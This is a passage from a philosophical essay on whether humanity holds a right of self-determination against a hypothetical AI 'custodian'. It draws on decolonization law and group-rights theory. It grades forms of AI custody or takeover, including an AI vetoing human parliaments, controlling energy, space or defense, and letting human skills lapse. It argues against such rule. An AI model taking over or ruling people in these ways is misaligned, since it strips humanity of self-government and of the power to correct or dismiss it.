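The claim that colonized peoples could not govern themselves was usually self-serving and often plainly racist, but an advanced AI system might really be better than people at running a civilization. One good reason for Resolution 1514's rule is that a ruler is a poor judge of whether its subjects still need to be ruled. That reason applies fully to a misaligned system, but it would be weaker against a system whose superior judgment people could check for themselves. Philosophers of colonialism disagree about whether good government can ever justify outside rule, and the legal texts do not settle the question.

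### What a people may choose instead of independence

Not every dependent people wanted a state of its own. The British delegate pointed out in 1960 that 14 British-administered territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, who had to think carefully about their future. The day after adopting Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly approved Resolution 1541, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960). Under it, a territory can reach full self-government through independence, free association with an independent state, or integration into one. Resolution 2625 later added any other status that a people freely determines.

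In free association, a people leaves some powers, commonly defense, to another state. The people must choose this status freely, through an informed and democratic process. They must also be able to decide their internal constitution without outside interference, and remain free to change their status later.

The Compacts of Free Association are the best-known examples. The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau were once part of a UN trust territory administered by the United States, and each now has a compact with the United States. They govern themselves, conduct their own foreign relations and have seats in the UN. The United States is responsible for their defense and can keep other countries' armed forces out. Either side can end a compact, but some American military rights can continue under separate agreements.

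Integration goes further, because the people gives up its separate status and joins the other state. The UN General Assembly therefore required complete equality, including the same citizenship and the same opportunity to take part in the legislature, the executive and the courts at every level. It did not require a right to leave, and it set stricter conditions for joining. The territory must already have reached an advanced stage of self-government. Its people must decide through universal adult suffrage, with full knowledge of the change, and the UN may supervise the process.

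Unpreparedness is therefore no excuse for withholding independence under one resolution, but it is a reason to doubt a people's decision to merge with another state under the other, and the two were passed a day apart. The difference makes sense because a people that governs itself badly can correct its mistakes, while one that joins another state by mistake may be unable to leave. If the same reasoning held for humanity, its incompetence would not justify imposing an AI custodian, and its poor understanding of AI systems would be a reason to doubt any vote to install one.

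It can be hard to tell whether a choice was free. In the 1960 debate, the Cuban delegate wanted the Assembly to recommend self-determination for Puerto Rico. The American delegate replied that Puerto Ricans did not want independence, because they had already freely chosen to be a self-governing commonwealth in association with the United States.

An older American arrangement resembles free association, except that the people under it did not choose it. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to stop the state of Georgia from imposing its laws on their land. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But he described Native American tribes as "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States was like that of a ward to his guardian. The Court decided that it had no jurisdiction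 because the Cherokee were not a foreign state. By the end of the 1830s, the federal government had driven most of them from their homes.

The Cherokee had their own government and a powerful protector, as Micronesia does today. But Micronesia chose its status and can change it, while the Cherokee could neither leave their protector nor get its highest court to hear their complaint.

### Four forms of AI custody

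None of this law addresses AI systems. It binds states and was written with human rulers in mind, so it applies to AI custody only by analogy, and some of its tests do not fit. For example, the UN General Assembly presumed that a territory was a colony if it was geographically separate, and ethnically or culturally distinct, from the country administering it. A custodian with data centers in every country is not geographically separate from anyone. However, distance does not seem essential to the wrong, since the 2024 opinion concerned land right next to the occupying state. If we assume for the sake of argument that humanity is enough like a people, we can use the legal conditions for a status short of independence to grade forms of custody.

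In the harshest form of AI control, people have only private freedoms. They have no elections or councils, and the AI system makes every public decision, however small. Humanity would have neither internal nor external self-determination, which is less than many colonies had. Even if the system governed extremely well, that would not give it a right to stay in power, just as it would not give an occupier that right.

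The custody case described at the start is a milder form of AI control, in which people have local government under an AI veto. A national government can overrule a city council without making the city a colony, because the city's residents vote in national elections and can run for national office. They share in the power that overrules them, much as Resolution 1541 requires when one people joins another. Under AI custody, no human being has any share in the veto. A human parliament would be much closer to the position of the Mauritian ministers in 1965, who held office under British authority. Even if the custodian never used its veto, the parliament could not change the arrangement, and its consent to any further loss of power would be as doubtful as the ministers' consent was. The custodian's control over energy would also conflict with a people's sovereignty over its natural resources.

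In principle, people and AI systems could instead share one government on equal terms. But if an AI system could copy itself a billion times, giving every copy a vote would soon leave people in a minority. Resolution 1541 dealt with human populations and offers no guidance on this.

A self-governing Earth is harder to judge. Suppose that people run the whole planet, including its armies, while an AI system controls everything beyond the atmosphere, a smaller version of Bales's Milky Way example. These people have full internal self-determination, but whether they lack external self-determination depends partly on what belongs to them. Lesotho is a sovereign state even though South Africa surrounds it, because a country has no right to its neighbor's land. If nobody has a prior claim to Mars, an AI system that settles it first may have taken nothing from humanity. If the rest of the solar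 system is humanity's territory, the International Court of Justice's reasoning about Chagos would suggest that the AI system has detached part of that territory without consent. Treaties on outer space mention "mankind", but it is unclear whether this gives humanity rights there.

Controlling a people's surroundings can also undermine their self-government. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded Lesotho, and later that month soldiers overthrew Lesotho's government. In its 2024 opinion, the Court likewise treated the Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services as impairing their self-determination. An AI system that controlled near space could disable satellites, block sunlight or decline to deflect an asteroid, so it might get its way on Earth without governing anything there. If people had not chosen this arrangement and could not change it, their position would resemble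 that of the Cherokee, who had their own government but whose guardian controlled their relations with the outside world.

The mildest of the four forms is an association that humans can end. People might, for instance, choose to let an AI system run their defense against other AI systems while keeping the power to dismiss it. Strictly speaking, this is not custody, because people can end it. It is also the only form that clearly resembles free association, provided that people chose it freely, understood it and kept control of their own constitution.

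It is hard to know whether people could really end such an association. The custodian might promise to leave if the annual assembly ever voted to dismiss it. Micronesia depends on a promise too, because it could not force the United States to respect the end of a compact. But if the United States broke its word, American voters and courts might object, and so might almost two hundred other governments. The duty to respect self-determination is *erga omnes* (owed to all states), so a weak people does not have to face its ruler alone. If one AI system governed all of humanity, no state would be outside its power, and nobody could refuse to recognize its rule without its permission. A promise to leave would then protect people much less, and they would need to control some means of ending the association themselves.

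They could also lose those means through disuse. After an AI system has run the power grids for fifty years, people may still have the right to dismiss it but no longer have anyone who can run the grids. Resolution 1541 requires that a people be free to change its status, but not that the change be easy. The Pacific states, for example, would give up American money if they ended their compacts. But at some point the change becomes so difficult that people are free to make it only in theory. To keep an association with an AI system voluntary, people might have to practice living without it, for example by having human engineers run the grids for a week every year.

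## Can a group hold a right that none of its members holds alone?

A legal system can give rights to almost anything, including companies and states, so a people can have a right to self-determination in international law. But whoever makes the law can also repeal it. If the right existed only in law, an AI custodian that controlled every legislature could abolish it, and custody would then no longer violate it. The complaint against custody must therefore rest on a moral right, which people could invoke against the law itself. Many philosophers deny that groups can have moral rights, though few deny that individuals can.

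### Rights as choices and rights as interests

Philosophers disagree about what a right is, and the two main theories give different answers about groups. On the choice theory, to have a right is to control someone else's duty. If you lend your neighbor $500, you can insist on repayment or let him off, and that control makes you the right-holder. On the interest theory, a right protects part of someone's well-being. In legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to put others under a duty. A newborn can have rights on this theory, although she cannot insist on anything or let anyone off.

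If rights are choices, only a group that can make choices can have them. Preda's *Group Rights and Shared Interests* (2013) suggests that any collection of people with a coherent procedure for making decisions would qualify. A trade union has such a procedure, but left-handed people as a group do not. Christian List and Philip Pettit, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require more. In their account, a group agent can form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. To have rights, it must also be able to make commitments and answer for them, as churches and companies do when they sign contracts.

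The choice theory has trouble explaining how babies can have rights, and Corlett (1994), in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, thinks it has similar trouble with groups. If babies can have rights because they have interests worth protecting, perhaps unorganized groups can too. Conquest makes the difficulty worse, because an invader who dissolved a nation's parliament, parties and courts would leave it unable to decide anything, and so, on this theory, apparently without a right to self-determination. A choice theorist can answer that the invader violated the right by destroying it, and that the survivors still have individual rights to organize again. But most people would probably say that thirty years later the nation itself still has a right to be free.

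The interest theory avoids this result, because a group can fare well or badly without being able to act. It leaves open whether the interests belong to the group or to its members.

### "Its" right or "their" right?

Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights, distinguishes two conceptions of them. On the corporate conception, a group right is "its" right, because the group is a single entity with its own moral standing and has rights much as a person does. On the collective conception, a group right is "their" right, because the members hold it together and none of them holds it separately, but only the individual members have moral standing.

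Some cases fit the corporate conception better. It may be in a football club's interest to drop a striker who has lost form, because the club is then more likely to win. As a member he shares that interest, but only because it is the club's, and personally he would much rather play. If he leaves, it is still the same club. People often think of nations this way too. Poland had no state for over a century, and many would say that the nation that regained independence in 1918 was the one that had lost it, although everyone who had seen the loss was dead. On the collective conception, the right-holders change with every birth and death. Jones thinks this makes little practical difference as long as new members have much the same interests as old ones.

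The collective conception makes better sense of why the human rights covenants include self-determination. A right held by a nation as a separate entity would be a strange human right, because a nation is not a human being. If Kenyans hold the right jointly, its holders are human beings. The collective conception also gives individuals less to fear, because there is no separate entity whose interests could override theirs.

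This assumes that individuals are what ultimately matters, which not everyone accepts. Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism like a religious principle. He prefers the corporate view of peoples in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, and sees no conceptual difficulty in giving rights to corporate groups. Individualists do often start from their principle without arguing for it, but this does not show that the principle is false, and cases where a group's survival does not serve its members' interests provide some evidence for it.

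Language is one such case. Réaume and Green (1989), in *Education and Linguistic Security in the Charter*, imagine an English-speaking Canadian province that forces French speakers to send their children to French schools and denies them English instruction. The policy would help French to survive. Réaume and Green think it would nevertheless violate the language rights of the French speakers, because the point of those rights is to let people choose in a secure environment, without unfair pressure to conform. If so, the rights exist for the sake of the speakers and not of the language. Self-determination seems similar in this respect. Resolution 1541 lets a people merge with another state, which would be odd if the right existed to keep peoples in being. (A defender of the corporate conception could reply that clubs also vote to dissolve themselves.)

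### Safe walkways and Raz's three conditions

Raz gave the collective conception its most influential form. He thinks a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies putting somebody under a duty.
2. People have this interest as members of a group, the interest is in a public good, and the right is a right to that good because it serves them as members.
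3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

A public good is available to everyone in the group, and one person's use of it does not leave less for the others. Street lighting is the usual example.

Jones describes a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians and a network of walkways would make them safe. Suppose the network would cost $40 million. One pedestrian's safety is important, but it would hardly oblige the city to spend that much. If the city has 200,000 pedestrians, the cost is $200 each, and their combined interests may well oblige the city to build it. The pedestrians would then have a right to the walkways as a group that none of them has alone.

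Jones uses this example partly to loosen Raz's second condition. The pedestrians have no officers, no common culture and no sense of belonging together. They count as a group only because they share an interest in walking safely. Walkways would also be useful to a person who lived alone in the city, so a collective right need not be a right to something essentially communal. If Jones is correct, a group needs neither organization nor a common identity to have a right.

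On this account numbers matter, which is unusual for rights. Freedom of expression, for example, protects an opinion however few people hold it. But some rights in law do depend on numbers. Réaume and Green explain that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms entitles English- and French-speaking minorities to have their children educated in their own language only "where numbers warrant", so no province has to create a school system for one child. They argue that this is partly because such schools provide benefits that only a group can have. For example, a school gives a small town somewhere to meet, and running it is part of the community's political life.

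Preda doubts that shared interests can produce a group right. In her version of the example, cyclists need a cycleway, and she asks why sharing that interest should give it more force. She compares any weight that sharing might add to each cyclist's interest to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which only gets louder. If a new interest did emerge from the combination, it would belong to the group as a separate entity, and the right would be corporate.

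The alternative is to add the interests up. Preda finds this more plausible, since it may be right to save many people from paralysis rather than one person from death. But adding interests up only shows that the city has a duty. Interest theorists usually say that rights explain duties, whereas here the total benefit explains the duty, and the right looks like a label added afterward. An interest theorist could answer that individual rights work the same way, because we also have to weigh one person's interest against the burden on others to find out whether it justifies a duty. Preda accepts that this part of her criticism applies to the interest theory more widely.

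Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if it takes many people's interests to justify a duty, those people need not hold the corresponding right jointly. The public's interest in a free press helps to justify a journalist's right not to name her sources, but the journalist holds the right. Similarly, each cyclist might have an individual right to a fair share of the city's resources, and a cycleway might be a sensible way to give thousands of cyclists their shares at once.

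Preda also thinks a jointly held right would be absurdly fragile. She compares joint holding to several people lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where everyone's effort is necessary. If a right were like that, one cyclist who sold her bicycle would destroy it for all the others. The comparison may be too strict. When a petition needs 10,000 signatures and gets 15,000, the signatories succeed together, although any one of them could withdraw without affecting the result. So a joint right could survive changes in membership. But this is no reason to prefer a joint right to a bundle of individual ones, and for cycleways Preda's explanation seems at least as good as Jones's. A stronger case for group rights would involve something that nobody can divide into shares.

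### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Denise Réaume calls a good participatory if it is good for you only when other people take part too, as with a lively party or a team game. Clean air is not participatory, because it would do you just as much good if nobody else were breathing it. She argues that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, it must be a group. For example, a violinist may have a right to play in the orchestra, but only the orchestra can have a right to play as an orchestra.

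Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, argues that individuals can also have rights to such goods. One objection is that people must take part in these activities voluntarily, and nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily. Morauta's counterexample is a jazz trio whose trumpeter, Stephen, is exhausted and would have to play a borrowed trumpet. He turns up only because of his obligations to the other players and the record label, yet the three improvise as well as they always do. What they do together is a participatory good, and another member of the trio could have had a right that Stephen play.

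Rights of this strength, which Morauta calls actualization rights, may be rare. For example, your interest in speaking your native language is probably too weak to oblige others to speak it with you. He thinks conditional rights, which are rights to take part if enough others choose to, are much more common. The right to marry is conditional, since it does not oblige anyone to marry you.

Morauta says that none of this casts doubt on the existence of group rights. But it does mean that showing a good is participatory does not prove that only a group has a right to it. Jones accepts the point and suggests that Réaume's argument leaves out the moral reason why a right like self-government belongs to the group. There would be no logical contradiction if one Kenyan alone had a right that Kenya govern itself. But the other Kenyans would then be self-governing only because he was entitled to it,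 so he would have a right over their lives that they themselves lacked. The right belongs to all Kenyans because they have equal moral standing.

Self-government appears to be at least partly a participatory good. People can enjoy safe streets and reliable buses under any competent ruler. But deciding together how to run their country is something none of them can do alone, and Stilz's "makers" have an interest in doing it. However, Morauta's definition also requires the activity to be valuable in itself, and someone who thinks elections matter only because they tend to produce good government will deny that self-government is.

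Preda argues that a right based on a joint activity belongs only to the people who engage in it, not to a whole nation. She points out that most people who speak Irish reasonably well use English in daily life. By this reasoning, the many people who take no part in politics would have no share in their country's right to self-determination. But someone who has ignored politics for years can still join in when the government plans a motorway through her village. An outsider who abolished elections would take that chance from her as well as from regular voters.

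Marmor (2001) raises another doubt in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* He counts democracy and political power among what he calls common goods, which people can enjoy only communally. Such a good exists only if other people value it, so a right to it would give them a duty to value it. He thinks that duty would conflict with their freedom to choose their own values, so people have no right to the good itself. Once it exists, they may have a right to a fair share of it, and democracy gives everyone an equal share of political power.

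A right to an equal share would not protect a colony, because it would be satisfied if every inhabitant had an equal vote for a council that decided nothing. But Marmor's reason for denying a stronger right concerns what members of a group may demand of each other, and a colony makes its demand of an outsider. Britain could leave Kenya without valuing Kenyan self-government. Marmor is also willing to assume that a minority can claim from the majority the conditions in which its culture could flourish. Similarly, a people that demands that an outsider stop ruling it is demanding the conditions for self-government.

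Preda calls one step in Réaume's reasoning illicit. Even if only a group could have a right to a participatory good, individuals might still have rights to the conditions that make it possible. A minority's claim to schools in its own language is largely a claim to money, which the state can divide. Preda also treats freedom from interference as something each member can claim separately. This works for speaking a language, because a government can leave some speakers alone while it silences others. It works less well for self-government, since Britain could not have left one Kenyan free to govern Kenya while it ruled the rest.

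A critic could still say that each Kenyan had a right to take part in governing Kenya if enough others did, and that colonial rule violated millions of these rights at once. Because self-government is indivisible, Britain could only respect all of these rights or none, but each could still belong to an individual.

Preda has another reason for thinking that self-determination requires the corporate conception. A self-governing people makes rules that bind its own members. If the members held this power jointly, each would have a right against himself, which seems incoherent. Only an entity separate from the members could have rights against them all. But the encyclopedia points out that tennis clubs and political parties make binding decisions all the time, and that a group's right to do so is "a simple description of democracy". Each member could owe obedience to the others, so nobody would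 have a right against himself. In any case, a people's complaint against a foreign ruler concerns what the outsider owes it, and the collective conception allows for rights against outsiders.

### Only individuals think and decide

Some critics reject group rights altogether. The philosopher Jan Narveson argues that only individuals can make decisions, have values, and literally reason. A nation has no mind apart from the minds of its citizens, so on his view it cannot hold a right of its own.

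Defenders of the corporate conception usually answer this by pointing to organizations whose decisions and obligations do not reduce to those of their members. Peter French's example is Gulf Oil. If the company pollutes a bay, it may have a duty to clean it up, and that duty is not simply the sum of its current employees' duties. Narveson could call this a useful legal fiction, and a loosely organized nation is in any case not much like a company. The collective conception avoids the problem. It is consistent with everything Narveson says about minds, because it requires only that thinking, deciding individuals sometimes have a right together.

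Michael Hartney argues that groups cannot have moral rights because only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. In a passage that Corlett quotes, Hartney stresses that he is not denying that groups exist. A nation might be more than the sum of its citizens and still matter only because of what it does for them. But Hartney's claim about value is not enough on its own to rule out group rights. List and Pettit also think that only individuals ultimately matter, yet they give groups rights because, and so far as, this benefits individuals.

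James Griffin argues, case by case, that some of the rights people claim for groups are not rights and that others reduce to the rights of individuals. Preda's treatment of cycleways shows how well this approach can work. It is least convincing for acts that people can only perform together. Each member of a congregation may have a right to attend a service, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that only the group can have the right to hold it. The encyclopedia makes the same argument about a population's act of self-determination, which differs from many people determining their own lives at the same time. Griffin's approach would still succeed if each person's conditional right to take part captured everything that matters about such an act. It is not obvious that this right does, because rights to join in a decision leave out the authority the decision has once people have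 made it.

Other sceptics doubt that groups have definite boundaries before somebody gives them rights. Imperial administrators decided which islands belonged to the colony of Mauritius, and the right of its people later covered that territory. This is a problem for the view that rights recognize ancient nations that exist apart from their members. It is less of a problem for the collective conception, under which an empire can create a group by giving people a common ruler and a common interest in ending his rule.

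### What a large, loosely organized group would need

Tens of millions of Kurds live across several countries and have no state of their own. On the choice theory, the Kurds as a whole could have a right to self-determination only if they had some procedure whose results counted as their decision. A congress might be enough if it could accept or refuse an offer of autonomy on behalf of all Kurds. Without such a procedure, particular Kurdish organizations might have rights, but the Kurds as a whole would not.

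A defender of the corporate conception who accepts the interest theory has to show that the Kurds form a continuing entity with interests of its own, such as an interest in survival, that do not reduce to the needs of individual Kurds. She does not have to show that they have a congress, but a long common history and a strong sense of nationality would help her case. The entity's interests could conflict with those of Kurds who preferred to assimilate, however, and she would have to say whose interests came first.

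Raz's account of self-determination is closer to this than his three conditions suggest. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Margalit and Raz derive the right from the value of belonging to "encompassing groups", whose cultures shape much of their members' lives. As Preda notes, they also say that such a group's interests are connected to its members' interests but do not reduce to them. A population that shared a ruler and little else would not qualify as an encompassing group.

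The collective conception, in Jones's looser form, requires the least of the group itself. The Kurds would need only a shared interest in governing themselves that was weighty enough to justify a duty in others, not a congress or a common culture. Having many members adds weight to that interest, but a large group also contains more people who want something else, and their interests count too. Outsiders' main duty would be to stop ruling, which would often be a small burden compared with building walkways. If the duty were so light that one person's interest could justify it, the right would be an individual one and would fail Raz's third condition. In practice the condition probably holds, because ending foreign rule changes the lives of everyone in the territory, and one person's interest could not justify that.

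Even then, an unorganized group could do little with its right. Its members would have a justified complaint against foreign rule, but the group could not choose between independence and free association or agree to new terms later. Humanity, which has no parliament, would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

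## Is humanity a group that could hold this right?

Humanity looks like what Peter French calls an aggregate, because it has no offices, rules or votes for deciding anything as one body. That alone may not rule out its holding this right, since some colonies had hardly any national institutions of their own until shortly before independence. But critics also doubt that humanity has what common institutions need to work.

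The political philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that exposure to the same forces does not make people a community. They must also "care about each other's fate, and want to share each other's fate" (quoted in Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, *Can there be a global demos*, 2009). By this standard, a pandemic that reaches every country does not by itself make its victims a people. As Laura Valentini explains in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy*, David Miller thinks democracy requires some convergence of interests and beliefs, and he finds too little trust and too few shared principles among the world's peoples to support it. Political theorists often express this objection by saying there is no global demos, meaning no worldwide body of people entitled and able to make decisions together democratically.

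### Who belongs, and what they can do together

List and Koenig-Archibugi think the debate has focused too much on who should belong to a demos and too little on what its members must be able to do together.

On one view of membership, everyone a decision may affect should have a part in making it. Greenhouse gases and epidemics cross every border, so for some decisions this principle includes all of humanity. Kymlicka thinks members need a common identity, and the group that shares one is usually a nation. The political theorist Robert Goodin replies that people's feelings of attachment are morally arbitrary. He thinks a shared history or territory matters only because it tends to link people's interests.

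Either principle allows a person to belong to different groups for different purposes. Humanity could be the right group to decide about the atmosphere but not about Kenya's schools. When decisions affect many people who feel no bond with each other, governments can try to widen people's sympathies or reduce the effects, for example by limiting trade. Under AI custody, they couldn't reduce the effects, because no country can limit its exposure to a system that controls every army. Custody would therefore give people a more complete common stake in the same decisions than trade or the climate has.

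List and Koenig-Archibugi think that humanity is a plausible candidate for a demos on global issues, because those issues affect everyone. But a group with the right members may still be unable to decide anything. Some theorists look for a general will that a well-informed observer could ascribe to the group, but its members may be too divided to act on it. Others look for a shared public debate, which may never produce a decision. List and Koenig-Archibugi's test combines the two ideas. It counts a group as a demos if the group could organize itself democratically so that it functions as a state-like agent. An agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences about the issues it faces and acts on them.

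A group can pass this test without having a state. It needs only the capacity to govern itself in this way, meaning that it would do so in some feasible circumstances reachable from the present ones. The population of Yugoslavia lacked that capacity as the country broke apart, while the population of Europe is closer to having it than it was a century ago. The commuters who could form a choir if they all learned the parts are a borderline case, because whether they have the capacity depends on how much rehearsal we judge feasible. List and Koenig-Archibugi accept that people can reasonably disagree about what is feasible.

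### Can eight billion people want something together?

An agent needs preferences that fit together. List and Koenig-Archibugi imagine a world with three camps of equal size, which rank three climate policies as follows:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Europeans, for example | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut | Nobody cuts |
| Some of the world's poor | Only rich countries cut | Nobody cuts | All countries cut |
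| Climate sceptics | Nobody cuts | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut |

Two thirds of this world would rather all countries cut than only the rich ones, and two thirds would rather only the rich ones cut than none. But two thirds would also rather no countries cut than all of them. Whatever the world chose, a majority would prefer something else, so there is no coherent answer to what humanity wants.

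If people's rankings were random, such cycles would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew, so humanity would be more prone to them than any nation. But real rankings are not random, and even a slight departure from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in real preferences, although List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked across borders.

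Consistent majorities are not enough. Suppose the camp that wants only rich countries to cut grows to 52 percent of the world. The cycle disappears because that camp now wins every vote, but the other 48 percent may be no more willing to accept the result. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require internal cohesion. Mostly this means that people see an issue in the same terms, though they can want different things, except perhaps on some fundamental matters. For example, they might all see an issue as a choice between more and less redistribution, with each person liking an option less the further it is from his own position. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences cannot form a cycle when everyone's rankings fit one scale in this way. The middle person's favorite option then beats or ties with every other.

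List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest a rough measure of cohesion, which is the largest share of a group whose rankings fit a single scale. In the climate example, any two camps fit on one scale but all three do not, so the world scores two thirds. If one camp grows to 52 percent and the others shrink to 24 percent each, the score rises to 76 percent, although they regard that world as just as divided. They compare their measures to a simple medical test, which can support a diagnosis without proving it.

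Their case study is the founding of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. When formal talks began in 1995, some states wanted a strong and independent court, but preferred a court under the UN Security Council to a weak one. Other states feared the great powers and wanted a weak court or none, but preferred an independent court to one the Council controlled. A third group wanted Council control, but preferred a weak court to an independent one. An early vote on each pair of options might have produced a cycle. In July 1998, however, 120 states voted for a strong court, with 7 against and 21 abstentions.

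The conference chair helped by putting together a package with a few concessions. But List and Koenig-Archibugi, drawing on studies of the negotiations, give much of the credit to persuasion. Supporters of the strong court used few threats or promises. They held conferences and workshops with other governments, while campaigners gave small delegations legal advice and free translations. Most of the states that had not taken a clear position came to support a strong court.

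This is limited evidence about humanity. List and Koenig-Archibugi use governments' positions as a stand-in for their populations' views, which they admit is very imperfect. China and the United States voted against the court and India abstained, so the governments of well over a third of the world's people did not support it. Still, the talks suggest that discussion can overcome a circular disagreement even on a global scale, at least on one issue.

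### A demos now, or only in the future?

Valentini considers several readings of the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy". She thinks one of them, that no decisions apply to everyone, is false. Border controls restrict everyone's movement, and decisions about trade and climate affect nearly everybody. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that people's stakes in such decisions are too unequal for equal votes to be fair. A decision about emissions, for example, matters more in the Maldives than in Britain. Valentini answers that people could have a say in proportion to their stakes.

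She agrees with the slogan if it means that a world democracy would not work today. She imagines a democratic climate authority that votes to make polluters pay, which would oblige the United States to accept millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. The United States would almost certainly refuse. But she does not think anyone has shown that a global demos could never exist. Canada and India are stable democracies despite great diversity. Voters might find world politics too complicated to follow, but they have the same difficulty in large countries, where they rely on political parties to follow much of it for them.

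Koenig-Archibugi has since tested some of the pessimists' factual claims. In *The Universal Republic* (2024), he considers a democratic world federation that could tax people and enforce laws but would leave most decisions to national and local governments. He used 120 years of data to model how a country's economic, cultural and social features predict the survival of its democracy, then applied the model to the whole world as if it were one country. In his summary of the book, *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, republished by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, he reports that a world democracy would be about as likely to survive as the average country that has been democratic at some point since 1900.

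Every country in the data had foreign neighbors and fewer than eight billion people, so this extrapolates far beyond anything that has existed. The summary also cites a survey of around 42,000 people in 17 countries, which found majority support for a democratic world government in every country except the United States. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster they support a world government, and Koenig-Archibugi accepts that many might change their minds once they had considered the implications.

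This evidence concerns whether humanity could govern itself, not whether an outsider may govern it. List and Koenig-Archibugi say that after the American invasion in 2003, Iraq's population was initially too divided to function as a demos. Few people would conclude from this that Iraqis had no right against permanent American rule. Under Resolution 1514, a people's lack of preparation likewise does not justify delaying its independence. If a people can have the right before it can govern itself democratically, so can humanity.

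If the right depended on the capacity, a custodian could also remove the right by removing the capacity, which is the problem that conquest poses for the choice theory. List and Koenig-Archibugi's definition suggests a way around this, because it lets a group count as a demos as long as nothing in its own nature prevents it from governing itself, even if other barriers do, such as the custodian's security forces. A weaker form of the test may still matter, because a right of self-government would be pointless for a group that could never govern itself even if left alone. Nothing so far shows that humanity is such a group.

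### Does a people need outsiders?

Kenyans under British rule could easily say who the outsiders were, but humanity has no foreigners. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies, wrote that humanity "has no enemy, at least not on this planet" (quoted in Kumankov 2015). He concluded that humanity as such cannot wage war. Someone who shares his view of politics might add that it cannot be a political community either.

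A more general version of the objection is that every group gets its identity by contrast with some other group. In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other*, Abizadeh (2005) discusses two arguments for this. One comes from Hegel, who thought I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognize as a self also recognizes me. The other comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks people develop a sense of self only in dialogue. Abizadeh replies that carrying these arguments over from individuals to groups is a fallacy. A child who grew up alone might never develop a normal sense of self, but villagers can develop a sense of being a village by talking to each other.

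A narrower objection is that self-determination is mainly a right against outsiders, so a group without outsiders would have a right against nobody. But suppose the people of a remote island have never met anyone else, and then a foreign warship arrives. It makes more sense to say that they had a right to govern themselves all along, though nobody had been in a position to violate it, than to say that they gained the right when the ship arrived. The same could be true of humanity before advanced AI.

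An AI ruler differs somewhat from the warship, because human engineers built it and trained it on human writing, and it may run in data centers in human cities. If membership depends on who is affected, an AI system may belong to the group that should decide, but only if it has interests that the decision could affect. Even then, one member among billions has no right to rule the others, so humanity would still have a complaint. That complaint would be more like a nation's against a homegrown dictator than a colony's against an empire. On Kymlicka's principle, a misaligned system would more clearly be an outsider, because it would not care about people's fate the way members of a community do.

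Custody might even give humanity the solidarity it lacks. Valentini considers an argument, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that a demos always forms through struggle against a despotic power, so a global demos would need a global despot. She answers that people might instead unite to manage shared dangers such as nuclear weapons. But if the argument were right, a takeover might turn humanity into a people at the moment it lost the power to act as one. The takeover would not have violated humanity's right to govern itself, because that right would not yet have existed. Once it did exist, the right could still count against continued custody, much as colonial rule helped to create peoples who then had a claim against it.

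### Mankind in international law

Some treaties treat mankind as having interests or rights. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind", and states may not claim the Moon or the planets as national territory. It also calls astronauts envoys of mankind, but creates no body that could act for mankind.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" and vests all rights in its mineral resources "in mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority, whose members are the states that have joined the convention, acts on mankind's behalf. Mankind therefore has a legal right and a body to exercise it, although the right is closer to ownership than to self-government.

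UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the responsibilities of present generations toward future generations is more relevant to self-government. It calls for every effort to ensure that present and future generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems. But it is not a binding treaty, and it is mainly about responsibilities.

A French draft came much closer to a right of humanity to govern itself. In September 2015 the former environment minister Corinne Lepage gave President Hollande a report containing the draft, the *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité*. The declaration's tenth article gives humanity "freedom of choice to determine its fate". According to Verfassungsblog's *The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind*, the aim was for the UN General Assembly to adopt it in 2016, but the Assembly did not. The draft counts past and future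 generations as part of humankind. The dead and the unborn may have interests in what happens, but they cannot take part in governing, so it is hard to see how they could share a right of self-government with the living.

The law of the seabed helps to answer the critic who would count one violation for each people under AI custody and none for humanity. Custody would end self-rule in Kenya and in Portugal, but the deep seabed belongs to neither country. If the custodian mined it to supply its factories, it would take nothing from either country's territory. Even if "mankind" is only legal shorthand for all the world's peoples acting together, as the critic might say, those peoples would have a joint claim that none of them has alone, and counting each people's loss of self-rule separately would leave out that claim.

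### Who may speak for humanity?

A right that belongs to all of humanity might threaten the right of smaller groups to govern themselves. In the 1790s Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian who sat in France's revolutionary National Convention, argued that only humankind as a whole was legitimately sovereign. If he was right, a country such as Kenya has no sovereignty of its own. The self-determination of large groups has conflicted with that of smaller ones before. When Biafra seceded from Nigeria in 1967, less than seven years after Nigerian independence, most governments supported Nigeria's territorial integrity, and Biafra lost the war that followed.

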